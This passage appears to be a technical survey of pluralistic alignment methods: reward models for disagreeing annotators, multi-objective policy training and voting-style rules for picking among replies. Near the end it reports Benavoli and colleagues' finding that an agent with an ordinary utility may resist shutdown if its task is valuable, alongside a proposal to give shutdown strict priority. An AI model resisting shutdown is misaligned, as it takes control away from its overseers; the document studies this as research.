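Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues first tested POPL on a synthetic problem whose options are numbers from 0 to 1. All annotators value an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half value higher options at twice their number, and half value them at zero. POPL found reward functions that matched both groups. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx), which samples reward functions according to how well they fit a Bradley–Terry model, matched only the group that liked the high numbers. POPL trains without group labels but needs them to choose a function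 for a group, which the researchers did using a small set of comparisons from that group.

In the gridworld test, an agent had to reach a goal through one of two doors, and two simulated groups preferred different doors. POPL produced policies for both groups. A comparison method, which fine-tuned many policies separately on the pooled data, produced policies for only one group. In simulated robotics tasks, one group wanted speed and the other wanted gentle movements. Over ten runs, POPL tended to find better policies for each group and a better compromise between them.

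The language-model test repeated the jailbreak experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The jailbreak rate is again how often a reward model scores the harmful answer above the safe one, and helpfulness is its accuracy at judging helpfulness. Each method except the standard one produces a range of rewards for a response. The "average" columns use the mean of that range, and the "cautious" columns use a value near the bottom. The table includes two versions of distributional preference learning (DPL), the method Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed.

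| Method | Jailbreak rate, average | Helpfulness, average | Jailbreak rate, cautious | Helpfulness, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% | – | – |
| DPL, mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| B-REx | 28.3% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% | 15.0% | 65.7% |

With average rewards, POPL had the lowest jailbreak rate, though it was about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. With cautious rewards, categorical DPL was slightly better than POPL on both measures, but the comparison isn't quite even because DPL used the 1st percentile of its rewards and POPL the 10th. The table doesn't show whether POPL's reward functions correspond to the two kinds of label, which is what the theorem is about.

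### Predicting a range of rewards

DPL keeps one model but has it predict a probability distribution of rewards for each response. In the mean-and-variance version, each response has a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that an annotator prefers x to y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

The categorical version instead assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

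Siththaranjan and colleagues use the predicted spread to detect hidden context. They calculate r², the share of variation in reward that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on both together. The lower value for the combined data correctly indicates that it mixes two standards. But mistakes also widen the spread, so a low r² doesn't prove that annotators have different values.

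DPL has been less successful with real disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested the mean-and-variance version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where it predicted 53% and 57% of annotators' choices, compared with 65% and 68% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels. They then changed the training to use the strength of each preference, including ties, and to allow for similar responses receiving similar rewards, which raised accuracy to 66% and 68%. The revised model was also somewhat better at spotting divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one agreed pair, it identified the divisive one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, because their reward gaps were about as large on divisive pairs as on agreed ones.

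DPL also doesn't record which people hold which view. If patients and doctors are equally common, Replies 1 and 4 both have a reward of 9 for half of the people and 2 for the other half, so their distributions are identical. These distributions don't show that the people who like Reply 1 dislike Reply 4. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that this matters when a system makes several choices in a row. Reply 1 followed by Reply 4 gives each group a total reward of 11, while Reply 1 twice gives patients 18 and doctors 4. A set of complete reward functions distinguishes these cases, which DPL's separate distributions can't do.

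### Matching the shares of opinion

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also learn a set of complete reward functions, but they give each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that prefer x have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer x. If 70% of annotators prefer x, functions with 70% of the weight should rank it higher. In practice, they look for a set whose average squared error is at most some small ε:

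$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p}(x,y) - p(x,y))^2\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here p is the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and p̂ is the total weight of the reward functions that score x above y. If the set consists of the reward functions of k randomly chosen annotators, weighted equally, the expected squared error of p̂ is at most 1/(4k). A small set can therefore be enough, since 25 functions bring the root-mean-square error down to 10 percentage points or less.

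Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions were better calibrated than any single function could be, and the improvement levelled off at about six functions. The single-function benchmark is fairly easy to beat because it treats the function as predicting that everyone agrees with it. A Bradley–Terry model can predict that only a certain share of people will prefer an option, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a set of functions would beat such a model.

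Matching the shares doesn't reveal the real groups. If half of the people are patients who rank Replies 1, 2 and 4 in that order, and half are doctors who rank them 4, 2, 1, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them 2, 1, 4 and half rank them 4, 1, 2. Pairwise data can't distinguish these two populations, even though Reply 2 is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only for a set that fits the shares.

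### A minority of 5%

Small minorities are hard to distinguish from error. If everyone prefers x and 10% of labels are wrong, 10% of the labels will favour y. If 5% of people prefer y and the error rate is the same, 14% of the labels will favour y. Telling these cases apart with reasonable confidence takes about 550 labels on the same pair. Recording who gave each label would make this easier, because people with a different view would disagree with the majority repeatedly on related pairs, while errors would be scattered.

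Strict unanimity gives the minority a veto only if at least one of its members is on the panel, and a random panel of 20 has a 64% chance of including one. Near-unanimity with five options overrules a lone minority member whenever the other panel members label the pair correctly.

With POPL, the minority's influence depends on chance and on how many pairs it disputes. Suppose the groups dispute one pair, and 5% of the comparisons on it come from the minority. The minority's reward function wins a selection only if one of the minority's comparisons comes up before any of the majority's, so it wins 5% of the time. With 100 candidates and 100 rounds, as in the synthetic experiment, that function would disappear in about 45% of runs, though random noise might recreate it. With 1,000 candidates, as in the language-model experiment, it would almost never disappear. If the groups dispute two unrelated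 pairs, and some candidates side with the minority on one and the majority on the other, the minority's function has to win on both pairs and is selected only 0.25% of the time. Labelling errors can also decide selections. If 10% of the labels on an undisputed pair are wrong, candidates that get that pair wrong win 10% of the time, twice the minority's 5% in the one-pair case.

DPL protects the minority only if the developer chooses a low enough percentile. Suppose 95% of people give one reply a score of 8 and the rest give it 0, while everyone gives another reply 6. If a model has learned these scores, the divisive reply wins on average, by 7.6 to 6. At the 1st percentile it scores 0 and loses, but at the 10th percentile it scores 8 and wins. In the mean-and-variance version it loses even at the 10th percentile, because that version replaces the two opinions with a bell curve whose 10th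 percentile is 5.4. However, comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so a real model might not learn these scores.

A pairwise-calibrated set should give the minority's view 5% of the weight. If a developer picks a function at random for each response, 5% of responses will follow the minority's view, regardless of who is asking. Training also gives little incentive to include the minority, since ignoring it adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared error on a disputed pair. With four annotators per pair, chance variation in who labels the pair adds almost five times as much.

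Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove outlying reward functions with little loss of calibration. A function is an outlier if it disagrees with randomly chosen annotators many times more often than the best possible function does. If 95% of annotators share one view and 5% share another, the majority's function disagrees with 5% of people on a disputed pair and the minority's with 95%, which is 19 times as many. This ratio is the same however few pairs the groups dispute. If a developer started with a perfectly calibrated set and removed every function with more than ten times the lowest disagreement, the minority's view would therefore be lost entirely, even if the groups differed on only one topic.

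## Training language models on dominance between responses

A developer who keeps several reward functions still has to train a policy on them, but standard training methods need one number for each response. Some recent methods keep the rewards separate for longer, and one trains directly on dominance between responses, but all of them still use weights somewhere.

### How adding up rewards cancels them

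In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt. Each response n has a reward r_n, and its advantage is

$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{SD}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where SD is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up first and compute one advantage from the totals.

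Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding the rewards before computing advantages loses information. Suppose a prompt has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, and the first response earns neither reward. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second response earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO instead computes an advantage for each reward and adds them, so a response that earns both rewards gets 1.41. In a test of tool use, this raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%.

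Opposing rewards can still cancel out under GDPO. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three responses in which two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Each response's two advantages are opposites, such as 0.58 and −0.58, so they add up to zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues, however, expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages here.

Normalising a reward by dividing it by its standard deviation also gives it a weight that changes from prompt to prompt. This stops a reward from gaining influence just because its scale is larger. But if responses barely differ on one reward, a lead of 0.1 on it can count for as much as a lead of 5 on another.

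Explicit weights can have surprisingly little effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on a length limit from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers to competition mathematics problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The policy still met the limit because doing so was much easier than solving the problems. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, since it gives correctness priority instead of just a larger weight. Under GDPO, this rule raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

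### Filtering out conflicting responses

*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with cancellation by ignoring any response that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. It also multiplies the remaining advantages by the share of the group's responses that were kept, so prompts with a lot of conflict have less influence.

Suppose the medical chatbot writes Replies 1, 2, 4 and 5 to the same prompt, and the rewards are the patients' and doctors' scores. Both sets of scores have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3.7.

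| | Scores (patients, doctors) | Advantages (patients, doctors) | GDPO: sum | GD2PO: after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 9, 2 | 1.22, −0.68 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Reply 2 | 6, 6 | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Reply 4 | 2, 9 | −0.68, 1.22 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Reply 5 | 1, 1 | −0.95, −0.95 | −1.89 | −0.95 |

The filter removes Replies 1 and 4, each of which is one group's favourite and below average for the other. Only Reply 2 becomes more likely. When stakeholders disagree, the filter therefore favours compromises, whether or not the developer intended this.

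Liu and colleagues also tested a softer filter that keeps a response if its total advantage is a large enough share of the combined sizes of its individual advantages. For Reply 1, the total is 0.54 and the sizes of the two advantages add up to 1.89, so the share is 29%. That is below both thresholds they mention using, 50% and 80%.

### Recovering dominance pairs

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, point out that the filter's decision about a response depends on the rest of its group. When they kept the responses fixed but enlarged the groups from 4 to 64, the decision changed for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three. Group Pareto-Dominance Policy Optimization (GPDPO) therefore keeps the filter but also learns from dominance pairs, which don't depend on the rest of the group:

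1. Compute each response's advantages and apply the filter.
2. Compare every pair of responses in the group and list those in which one dominates the other.
3. Keep the pairs that include at least one filtered-out response.
4. Add a penalty for each of these pairs to the usual training loss.

The penalty depends on how far training has changed the probability of each response. Let u(y) be the average, over the tokens in response y, of the log of the new probability divided by the probability when the policy wrote it. If y_w dominates y_l, the penalty is

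$$\ell(y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry penalty, with a change in log-probability in place of a reward. It falls as the dominating response becomes more likely relative to the other. If one of the two responses passed the filter, GPDPO treats its u as a constant, so the pair affects only the filtered-out response. The full loss is

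$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda L_{\text{pair}},$$

where L_base is the loss from GD2PO and L_pair is the average penalty over all the selected pairs. Xu and colleagues set both β and λ to 0.1.

In the example, Replies 1 and 4 both dominate Reply 5. GPDPO uses these two pairs to make Replies 1 and 4 more likely, without ranking them against each other or against Reply 2. Reply 2 also dominates Reply 5, but both passed the filter, so the base loss handles them. If the group had contained Reply 3 instead of Reply 5, the only dominance pair would have been Reply 2 over Reply 3. Both would have passed the filter, so GPDPO would have added nothing.

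The pairwise penalty needs no weights on the rewards, but the base loss adds the normalised advantages with equal weights. If two responses pass the filter with advantages of (1.5, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.7), neither dominates the other, but the base loss favours the first because its advantages sum to 1.6 and the second's sum to 1.4.

The base loss also has far more influence than the pairs. In one run, GPDPO found about 260 pairs per training step. With λ and β at 0.1, each pair would at first push its filtered-out response roughly a hundredth as hard as the base loss pushes a response with an advantage of 1.

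### Experiments on tool use

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters to call software tools. They used 3,920 training examples and four responses per prompt. The correctness reward compares the tool call with a reference answer, and the length reward increases with the number of words of reasoning, up to 512. Some runs also had a format reward for using the required structure. The table shows accuracy on the 597 questions of API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use.

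| | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, two rewards | 60.5% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| 4B, two rewards | 64.8% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| 1.7B, three rewards | 59.8% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| 4B, three rewards | 64.2% | 62.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |

GPDPO was the most accurate in all four settings, but its leads over the next-best method were only 15, 3, 5 and 7 questions. Each result comes from one training run, evaluated once. In the GD2PO experiments, which used the same benchmark with other models, Liu and colleagues repeated each run five times and found standard deviations of 1 to 8 percentage points. It is encouraging that GPDPO led in every setting, but any one of these leads could be due to chance.

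The best evidence that dominance itself helps comes from a variant that ranked the same kind of pairs by total reward instead. With the smaller model and two rewards, its accuracy was 61.8%, below both GPDPO and the filter alone. So extra comparisons don't seem to help unless the rewards agree on them. This comparison also uses only one run of each variant.

Xu and colleagues also examined the responses the filter removed. With two rewards, 88.4% of them dominated or were dominated by at least one other response in their group, and with three rewards 86.7% did. This suggests that the filter discards a lot of agreement between the rewards. However, about 44% of the removed responses were only dominated by others and did not dominate any themselves.

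Most of this agreement also depends on ties. With two rewards, 88% of the dominance pairs had equal scores on one of them. In 56% of all the pairs, the responses were equally correct and one contained more reasoning, so the pairs mainly trained the model to reason at greater length. A variant that excluded ties by requiring a higher score on every reward reached 63.5%, which is 1.51 percentage points below the full method, or nine fewer correct answers.

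### From reward conflicts to human disagreement

These rewards came from automatic rules, not from people, and a developer would normally want all of them. They were also fairly compatible. By the end of training, every method reached at least 95% of the maximum length reward, and conflicts between the rewards had become less common.

Conflicts between stakeholders may not fade in this way. When Liu and colleagues trained models with separate rewards for usefulness and harmlessness, the two rewards conflicted throughout training. The filter still slightly raised the average of the two rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 5.60 under GDPO to 5.70. Xu and colleagues didn't test GPDPO on that task.

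With many annotators, GPDPO would also find fewer pairs. If ten annotators scored independently, a response would have a dominance relation with at least one of three others only about 0.6% of the time. Coarse scores would produce more ties and therefore more pairs, but if nine annotators are indifferent between two responses, the pair reflects only the tenth annotator's preference. The experiments suggest that dominance can help with a few compatible criteria, but they don't show whether it helps when people want opposite things.

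### Overriding an objection

The opposite approach is to discount the objection instead of the response. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that methods which refuse to make any objective worse can get stuck, because reaching a better policy may require a temporary loss on one objective. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, multiplies each advantage by its weight w_k and by a factor m_k before adding them up:

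$$A = \sum_k w_k m_k A_k, \qquad m_k = \frac{2}{1+e^{S_k/\tau}} \ \text{ if } A_k < 0 \text{ and } S_k \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } m_k = 1.$$

S_k is a weighted sum of the other objectives' advantages, and τ controls how sharply m_k falls as S_k rises. If the other objectives gain enough, m_k is close to zero and objective k's loss has little effect.

The method computes advantages token by token, but the table's figures illustrate the effect. With equal weights and τ = 0.05, the doctors' objection to Reply 1 disappears, and the reply's combined advantage is 0.5 × 1.22, or 0.61. Reply 4 also gets 0.61, and Reply 2 gets 0.41. Pareto-Lenient Consensus therefore favours the two disputed replies over the compromise, which is the reverse of what the filter does.

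A small gain on one objective can outweigh a large loss on another. If a reply had advantages of 0.2 for patients and −2 for doctors, m for the doctors would be about 0.04, and the combined advantage would be slightly positive. Tan and colleagues expect this leniency to fade as training stabilises and the remaining gains on the other objectives shrink, though they acknowledge it could last longer in noisy settings. When stakeholders are directly opposed, almost any change benefits someone, so the leniency might not fade at all.

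In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness received an average score of 7.49 from a language-model judge. A method that searches for updates that improve every objective scored 7.03, and one that writes target rewards into the prompt scored 6.49. But a model trained on only one of the two rewards scored 7.13, more than either of these, so the competing methods were not very strong. The results also depended on τ. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the total reward was 2.72 at τ = 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1.

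This method uses weights twice, in S_k and in the final sum. S_k adds up advantages from different reward models, so the scales of those advantages also matter.

### Setting minimum levels

A developer may find it easier to choose a minimum standard than a weight. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximises one primary objective while keeping each of the others above a threshold. Each objective is the chance that a criterion prefers the policy's response to a comparison response. The optimal policy has the form

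$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p_1(y) + \sum_{k \ge 2} \lambda_k\, p_k(y)}{\tau}\right),$$

where p_k(y) is the chance that criterion k prefers response y, π_ref is a reference policy, and τ now sets how closely the new policy must stay to it. The multipliers λ_k act as weights. Training raises a multiplier when its criterion is below the threshold and lowers it when there is room to spare.

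In the medical example, setting a threshold implies a weight. If the chatbot maximises the patients' average score while keeping the doctors' average at 4 or above, ignoring the reference policy, its best choice is to give Reply 1 half the time and Reply 2 half the time. The average score is then 7.5 from patients and 4 from doctors. This implies that the doctors' score has 0.75 times the weight of the patients' score, because Replies 1 and 2 then tie at 10.5 and Reply 4 gets only 8.75. The threshold applies only to the average, so half of the users still receive a reply that doctors score 2.

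Suitable thresholds are hard to know in advance, so Agnihotri's algorithm regularly resets each one to a fraction of the level that an earlier version of the policy reached. The developer chooses these fractions instead of weights. In principle, the level reached on an objective could fall slightly with every reset.

In a small test with three options, the method gave equal probability to the two that were undominated. Its results on language models were more mixed. The main comparison was with PARM, which uses a single reward model for all the criteria. On Zephyr-7B, Agnihotri's method scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 for PARM. On Mistral-7B, PARM scored higher on helpfulness, 0.48 to 0.45, and the two methods tied on harmlessness. With humour as a third objective, Agnihotri's method led on helpfulness and humour but trailed on harmlessness,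 0.17 to 0.23. The earlier paper on the method, *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), leaves a rigorous theoretical analysis to future work.

### Letting users supply the weights

*Which Preferences to Train On?* lets the user choose the weights. Its method, MAESTRO, trains one policy to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, it draws many weights, puts them in the prompt and rewards the policy with the matching weighted sum.

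The policy may still perform badly on weights that rarely come up in training. MAESTRO therefore alternates between two updates. One shifts the distribution of weights toward those on which the policy earns the least reward, and the other trains the policy on weights drawn from the new distribution. Of the three fixed distributions it was compared with, the one concentrated near equal weights did best at balancing harmlessness and helpfulness but worst at balancing humour and helpfulness. A developer who fixed the distribution in advance would therefore favour some users' weights without knowing which.

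When trained for harmlessness and helpfulness on the BeaverTails dataset, MAESTRO had an average weighted reward of 0.76 over five runs under the weights where it did worst, compared with 0.41 for the next-best method. Training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, while training a separate policy for each of 11 sets of weights took 101.94. MAESTRO's reward advantage largely disappeared on summarisation, where a method that merges several trained models had a higher reward under its own worst weights.

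As with rubric weights, the stated percentages don't fully determine each reward's influence. MAESTRO uses ranks to compare rewards when it shifts the distribution of weights, but it trains the policy on the raw weighted sum, so a reward with a wider range of scores can count for more.

A weighted sum can also miss undominated options whatever the weights, such as (4, 4) in the earlier example with (10, 0) and (0, 10). *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead minimises the largest weighted loss. If each option's losses are its distances from 10, equal weights select (4, 4), whose largest loss is 6, compared with 10 for the other two. Other weights can select the other undominated options, but someone still has to choose the weights.

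Letting users set the weights works best when each user receives a separate response. If patients and doctors have to share one reply, they still need to agree on the weights. Users could also give harmlessness no weight. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the trained model listed species at that setting, and refused to answer when harmlessness had all the weight. To prevent harmful answers, a developer would have to restrict the weights users can choose, and so decide how much harmlessness users can trade away.

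## Choosing among the undominated options

A chatbot normally sends one reply, so after discarding Reply 3, the medical chatbot still needs a tie-breaking rule to choose among Replies 1, 2, 4 and 5.

### The rule inside every reward

A developer who trains a policy on a single reward number already has a rule for choosing among undominated replies, because the numbers rank every pair. There are 120 ways to rank five replies without ties. The filter found only that Reply 2 is better than Reply 3, which rules out half of them. Of the remaining 60, 24 put Reply 2 first, and Replies 1, 4 and 5 each come first in 12. A reward that respects dominance must still produce one of these rankings, or one with ties, and dominance doesn't determine which. If nobody chose the ranking deliberately, it came from something like the mix of annotators or which responses happened to be in the sample.

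In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure these hidden rules. They used 21 written principles as sources and had GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each one. They call a pair a consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, which is the same as dominance. In two datasets of human safety judgements, principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. The remaining pairs were either a consensus or had no principle favouring either response.

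When two principles conflict, an annotator's choice shows which one took priority. Buyl and colleagues count how often the annotator sides with each principle, then fit a Bradley–Terry model with principles in place of responses, which gives each principle a priority weight. Reward models trained on human choices could closely match people's priorities, but training a language model on those reward models didn't reliably pass the priorities on. A developer who has checked the reward model therefore can't assume that the policy will follow the same tie-breaking rule.

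Annotators also went against the principles' consensus in 28.9% of consensus cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of these cases, but they suggest that a reward fitted to overall preferences may score a response above one that dominates it under the written principles.

### The main rules

The table applies the most common rules to the five replies.

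| Rule | How it chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Highest total score | Reply 4 (18) |
| Pairwise majority | Beats every other reply by majority vote | Reply 4 |
| Borda count | Most points for replies ranked below it | Reply 4 (8) |
| Product | Highest product of scores | Reply 2 (180) |
| Maximin | Highest worst score | Replies 2 and 3 tie (5) |
| Leximin | Maximin, then second-worst score, and so on | Reply 2 |
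| Priority order | Best by the top source, with later sources used only for ties | Reply 1, 4 or 5 |
| Random priority (lexicase selection) | Priority order drawn at random each time | Replies 1, 4 and 5, a third each |

The sum ranks Reply 4 above Reply 2, 18 to 17, even though patients give Reply 4 only 2. The product is more sensitive to low scores, so it ranks Reply 2 higher, 180 to 126. Plain maximin uses only the worst score, so it ties Reply 2 with Reply 3, even though Reply 2 dominates Reply 3. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of Reply 2 by comparing the second-worst scores, 6 and 5.

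The sum, the product and maximin belong to one family, which *Balancing Act* (2024) uses to choose among reward functions designed by a language model. With n sources, the rule picks the option with the highest generalised mean,

$$M_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks options as the product does. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. For the five replies, the choice switches from Reply 4 to Reply 2 when p falls below about 0.62. *Balancing Act* argues that stating the rule openly makes the trade-off more transparent. It does, but a developer cannot tell from the scores whether p should be above or below 0.62. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) similarly separates the statistical task of learning each party's preferences from the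 normative choice of how to combine them.

Changing the rule doesn't always change the result. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), a language model wrote candidate statements for a group, and a reward model predicted how each member would rate them. The researchers selected statements by different rules, including the average and the product of the predicted ratings, and asked people to rate the selected statements. The choice of rule didn't have the expected effect on the group's welfare. Perhaps the candidates were too similar, or the predictions too imprecise, for the rules to make a difference.

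### Changing the scores without changing the rankings

The next table shows what happens if we triple the patients' scores, add two points to each, or count the safety reviewers as four identical sources. None of these changes affects the undominated set.

| Rule | Original | Patients' scores tripled | Patients' scores plus 2 | Four copies of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
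| Pairwise majority | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Borda count | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Product | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximin | 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Leximin | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Priority order | 1, 4 or 5 | Same | Same | Same |
| Random priority | 1, 4, 5 equally | Same | Same | 5 in two-thirds of draws |

Tripling the patients' scores makes the sum pick Reply 1, their favourite. Maximin and leximin now pick Reply 4, the patients' second-worst option, because the patients' score for it rises from 2 to 6 and they no longer appear badly off. A group that exaggerates its scores can therefore gain under the sum and lose under maximin.

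To use the sum, a developer has to know that a one-point gain means the same to patients as to doctors. Maximin and leximin ignore the size of differences but compare levels, so a patient's score of 5 has to mean the patient is as well off as a doctor who gives a 5. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that a person's behaviour can't show whether scores are comparable in these ways. Multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves their best policy unchanged, so an observer can't tell the original rewards from the altered ones. They also note that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted that utilities can be compared between people at all.

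Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the reward gap between two options depends on how consistently the group chooses one over the other. If one group chooses x over y 90% of the time, its reward gap is log 9, or 2.20, while a group that chooses x 60% of the time has a gap of 0.41. Adding the two groups' rewards would therefore give the more consistent group's view of this pair more than five times as much weight, even if both groups cared equally about the result.

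### Where the product's zero comes from

Tripling one source's scores triples every reply's product, so the choice stays the same. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents this as a practical advantage, since developers don't need to tune the relative scales of their rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) cites a stronger result, by Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, that the product is the only rule of its kind that never picks a dominated option, treats sources alike, ignores the scale of each source, and ranks any two options independently of the others.

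But the product depends on where each scale starts. Adding two points to the patients' scores makes the products 240 for Reply 2 and 252 for Reply 4, so Reply 4 wins. Bradley–Terry reward models have no natural zero, so multiplying their outputs is meaningless until the developer chooses a zero for each model. Negative scores cause a further problem because two of them multiply to a positive number.

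The developer could set each source's zero at the bottom of the scoring scale, as in the original table, or at the source's lowest score among the available replies. Patients and doctors both rate Reply 5 lowest, at 1, and safety reviewers rate Reply 1 lowest, at 4. Measured from these scores, Reply 2 has gains of 5, 5 and 1, with a product of 25, and Reply 4 has gains of 1, 8 and 3, with a product of 24, so Reply 2 wins. But if Reply 1, which nobody was going to send, weren't available, the safety reviewers' zero would rise to 5, Reply 2's product would fall to 0, and Reply 4 would win. In bargaining problems, the zero is usually what each party would get under the default option, which is at least defined independently of the list of replies.

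Alamdari and colleagues conclude that rules unaffected by either kind of change are strongly preferable. That excludes the sum, the product and maximin, and leaves the rules that use only rankings.

### Rules that use only rankings

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to choose a policy for people with different rewards. They measure a policy's rank for each person as the share of all possible policies that the person likes less, because policies can randomise, which makes them infinite in number and impossible to list in order. Each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Across all policies, these frequencies form a geometric shape, and the share is the fraction of its volume taken up by the policies the person likes less.

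One of their rules, the proportional veto core, lets any group containing x% of the people veto x% of the options. With three sources and four undominated replies, each source can veto its last choice. Patients and doctors each veto Reply 5, and safety reviewers veto Reply 1. Two sources together can also block a reply if both prefer the same two other replies to it. No pair does so for Reply 2 or Reply 4, so those two remain. Unlike the veto under dominance, this veto can remove an option from the undominated set.

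Another rule, quantile fairness, selects the option whose lowest rank across all people is as high as possible. Among the five replies, patients and doctors each prefer Reply 2 to three others, while safety reviewers prefer it to one and rate it equal to another. Reply 4 has a worse lowest rank, because patients prefer it only to Reply 5. Replies 2 and 3 tie under this rule, and comparing their other ranks, as leximin does with scores, selects Reply 2. Tripling the patients' scores no longer changes the choice. In the researchers' experiments, quantile fairness seemed especially appealing.

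Near-copies of one reply can shift the ranks of the others, as with the Borda count. Measuring volume avoids dependence on which options were sampled, but it counts every possible policy, including many that no one would consider. Like dominance, ranks also ignore how much better one option is than another.

Rankings don't solve the problem of repeated sources either. A rubric might contain four safety criteria that always agree, perhaps because different people wrote them. With four copies of the safety score, Reply 5 wins on the sum by 42 to 39 and beats every other reply by majority vote, although patients and doctors both rate it lowest. Repeating a score doesn't affect maximin because it can't change the minimum.

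### Strict and random priority

A priority order avoids comparing scores and isn't affected by copies. Benavoli and colleagues favour it for instructions to shut down. They show that, under an ordinary utility function, an agent may resist shutdown if finishing its task is worth enough. If shutdown has strict priority, no amount of success on the task can compensate for ignoring the instruction. They suggest that a developer's instructions could have the same priority over a user's.

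Strict priority works best when the top source makes coarse distinctions. Many actions comply fully with a shutdown instruction, so the agent can use its other goals to choose among them. When the top source gives finely graded scores, one option usually scores highest and the other sources have no influence. Putting safety first selects Reply 5, which scores three points higher than Reply 4 on safety but eight points lower with doctors.

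Random priority shares this power by drawing a new order each time. Each source has a one-in-three chance of coming first and getting its favourite, so the chatbot sends Reply 1, 4 or 5 and never Reply 2. Patients and doctors each give the replies it sends an average score of 4, but both give Reply 2 a 6.

The neglect of compromises is a general feature of lexicase selection. La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017) prove in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* that it selects only from the boundaries of the undominated set. In their example of five programs and four tests, one undominated program ties for the lowest average error, 2.5, but has no chance of selection. It ties for best on only one test, and every other test eliminates it in favour of a specialist.

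They also study a version that keeps every candidate within a certain distance of the best remaining one. For each test, they set this distance to the median gap between a candidate's score and the median score. For the replies, the distance is three points on the patients' and doctors' scores and one point on safety. If patients come first, Replies 1 and 2 survive, and the doctors' scores later eliminate Reply 1. Over all six orders, this version picks Reply 2 half the time, Reply 5 a third of the time and Reply 4 a sixth of the time. It can therefore pick compromises, but it can also pick dominated options. Reply 3 could win if the distance were four points on every score, so a developer should apply the dominance filter first.

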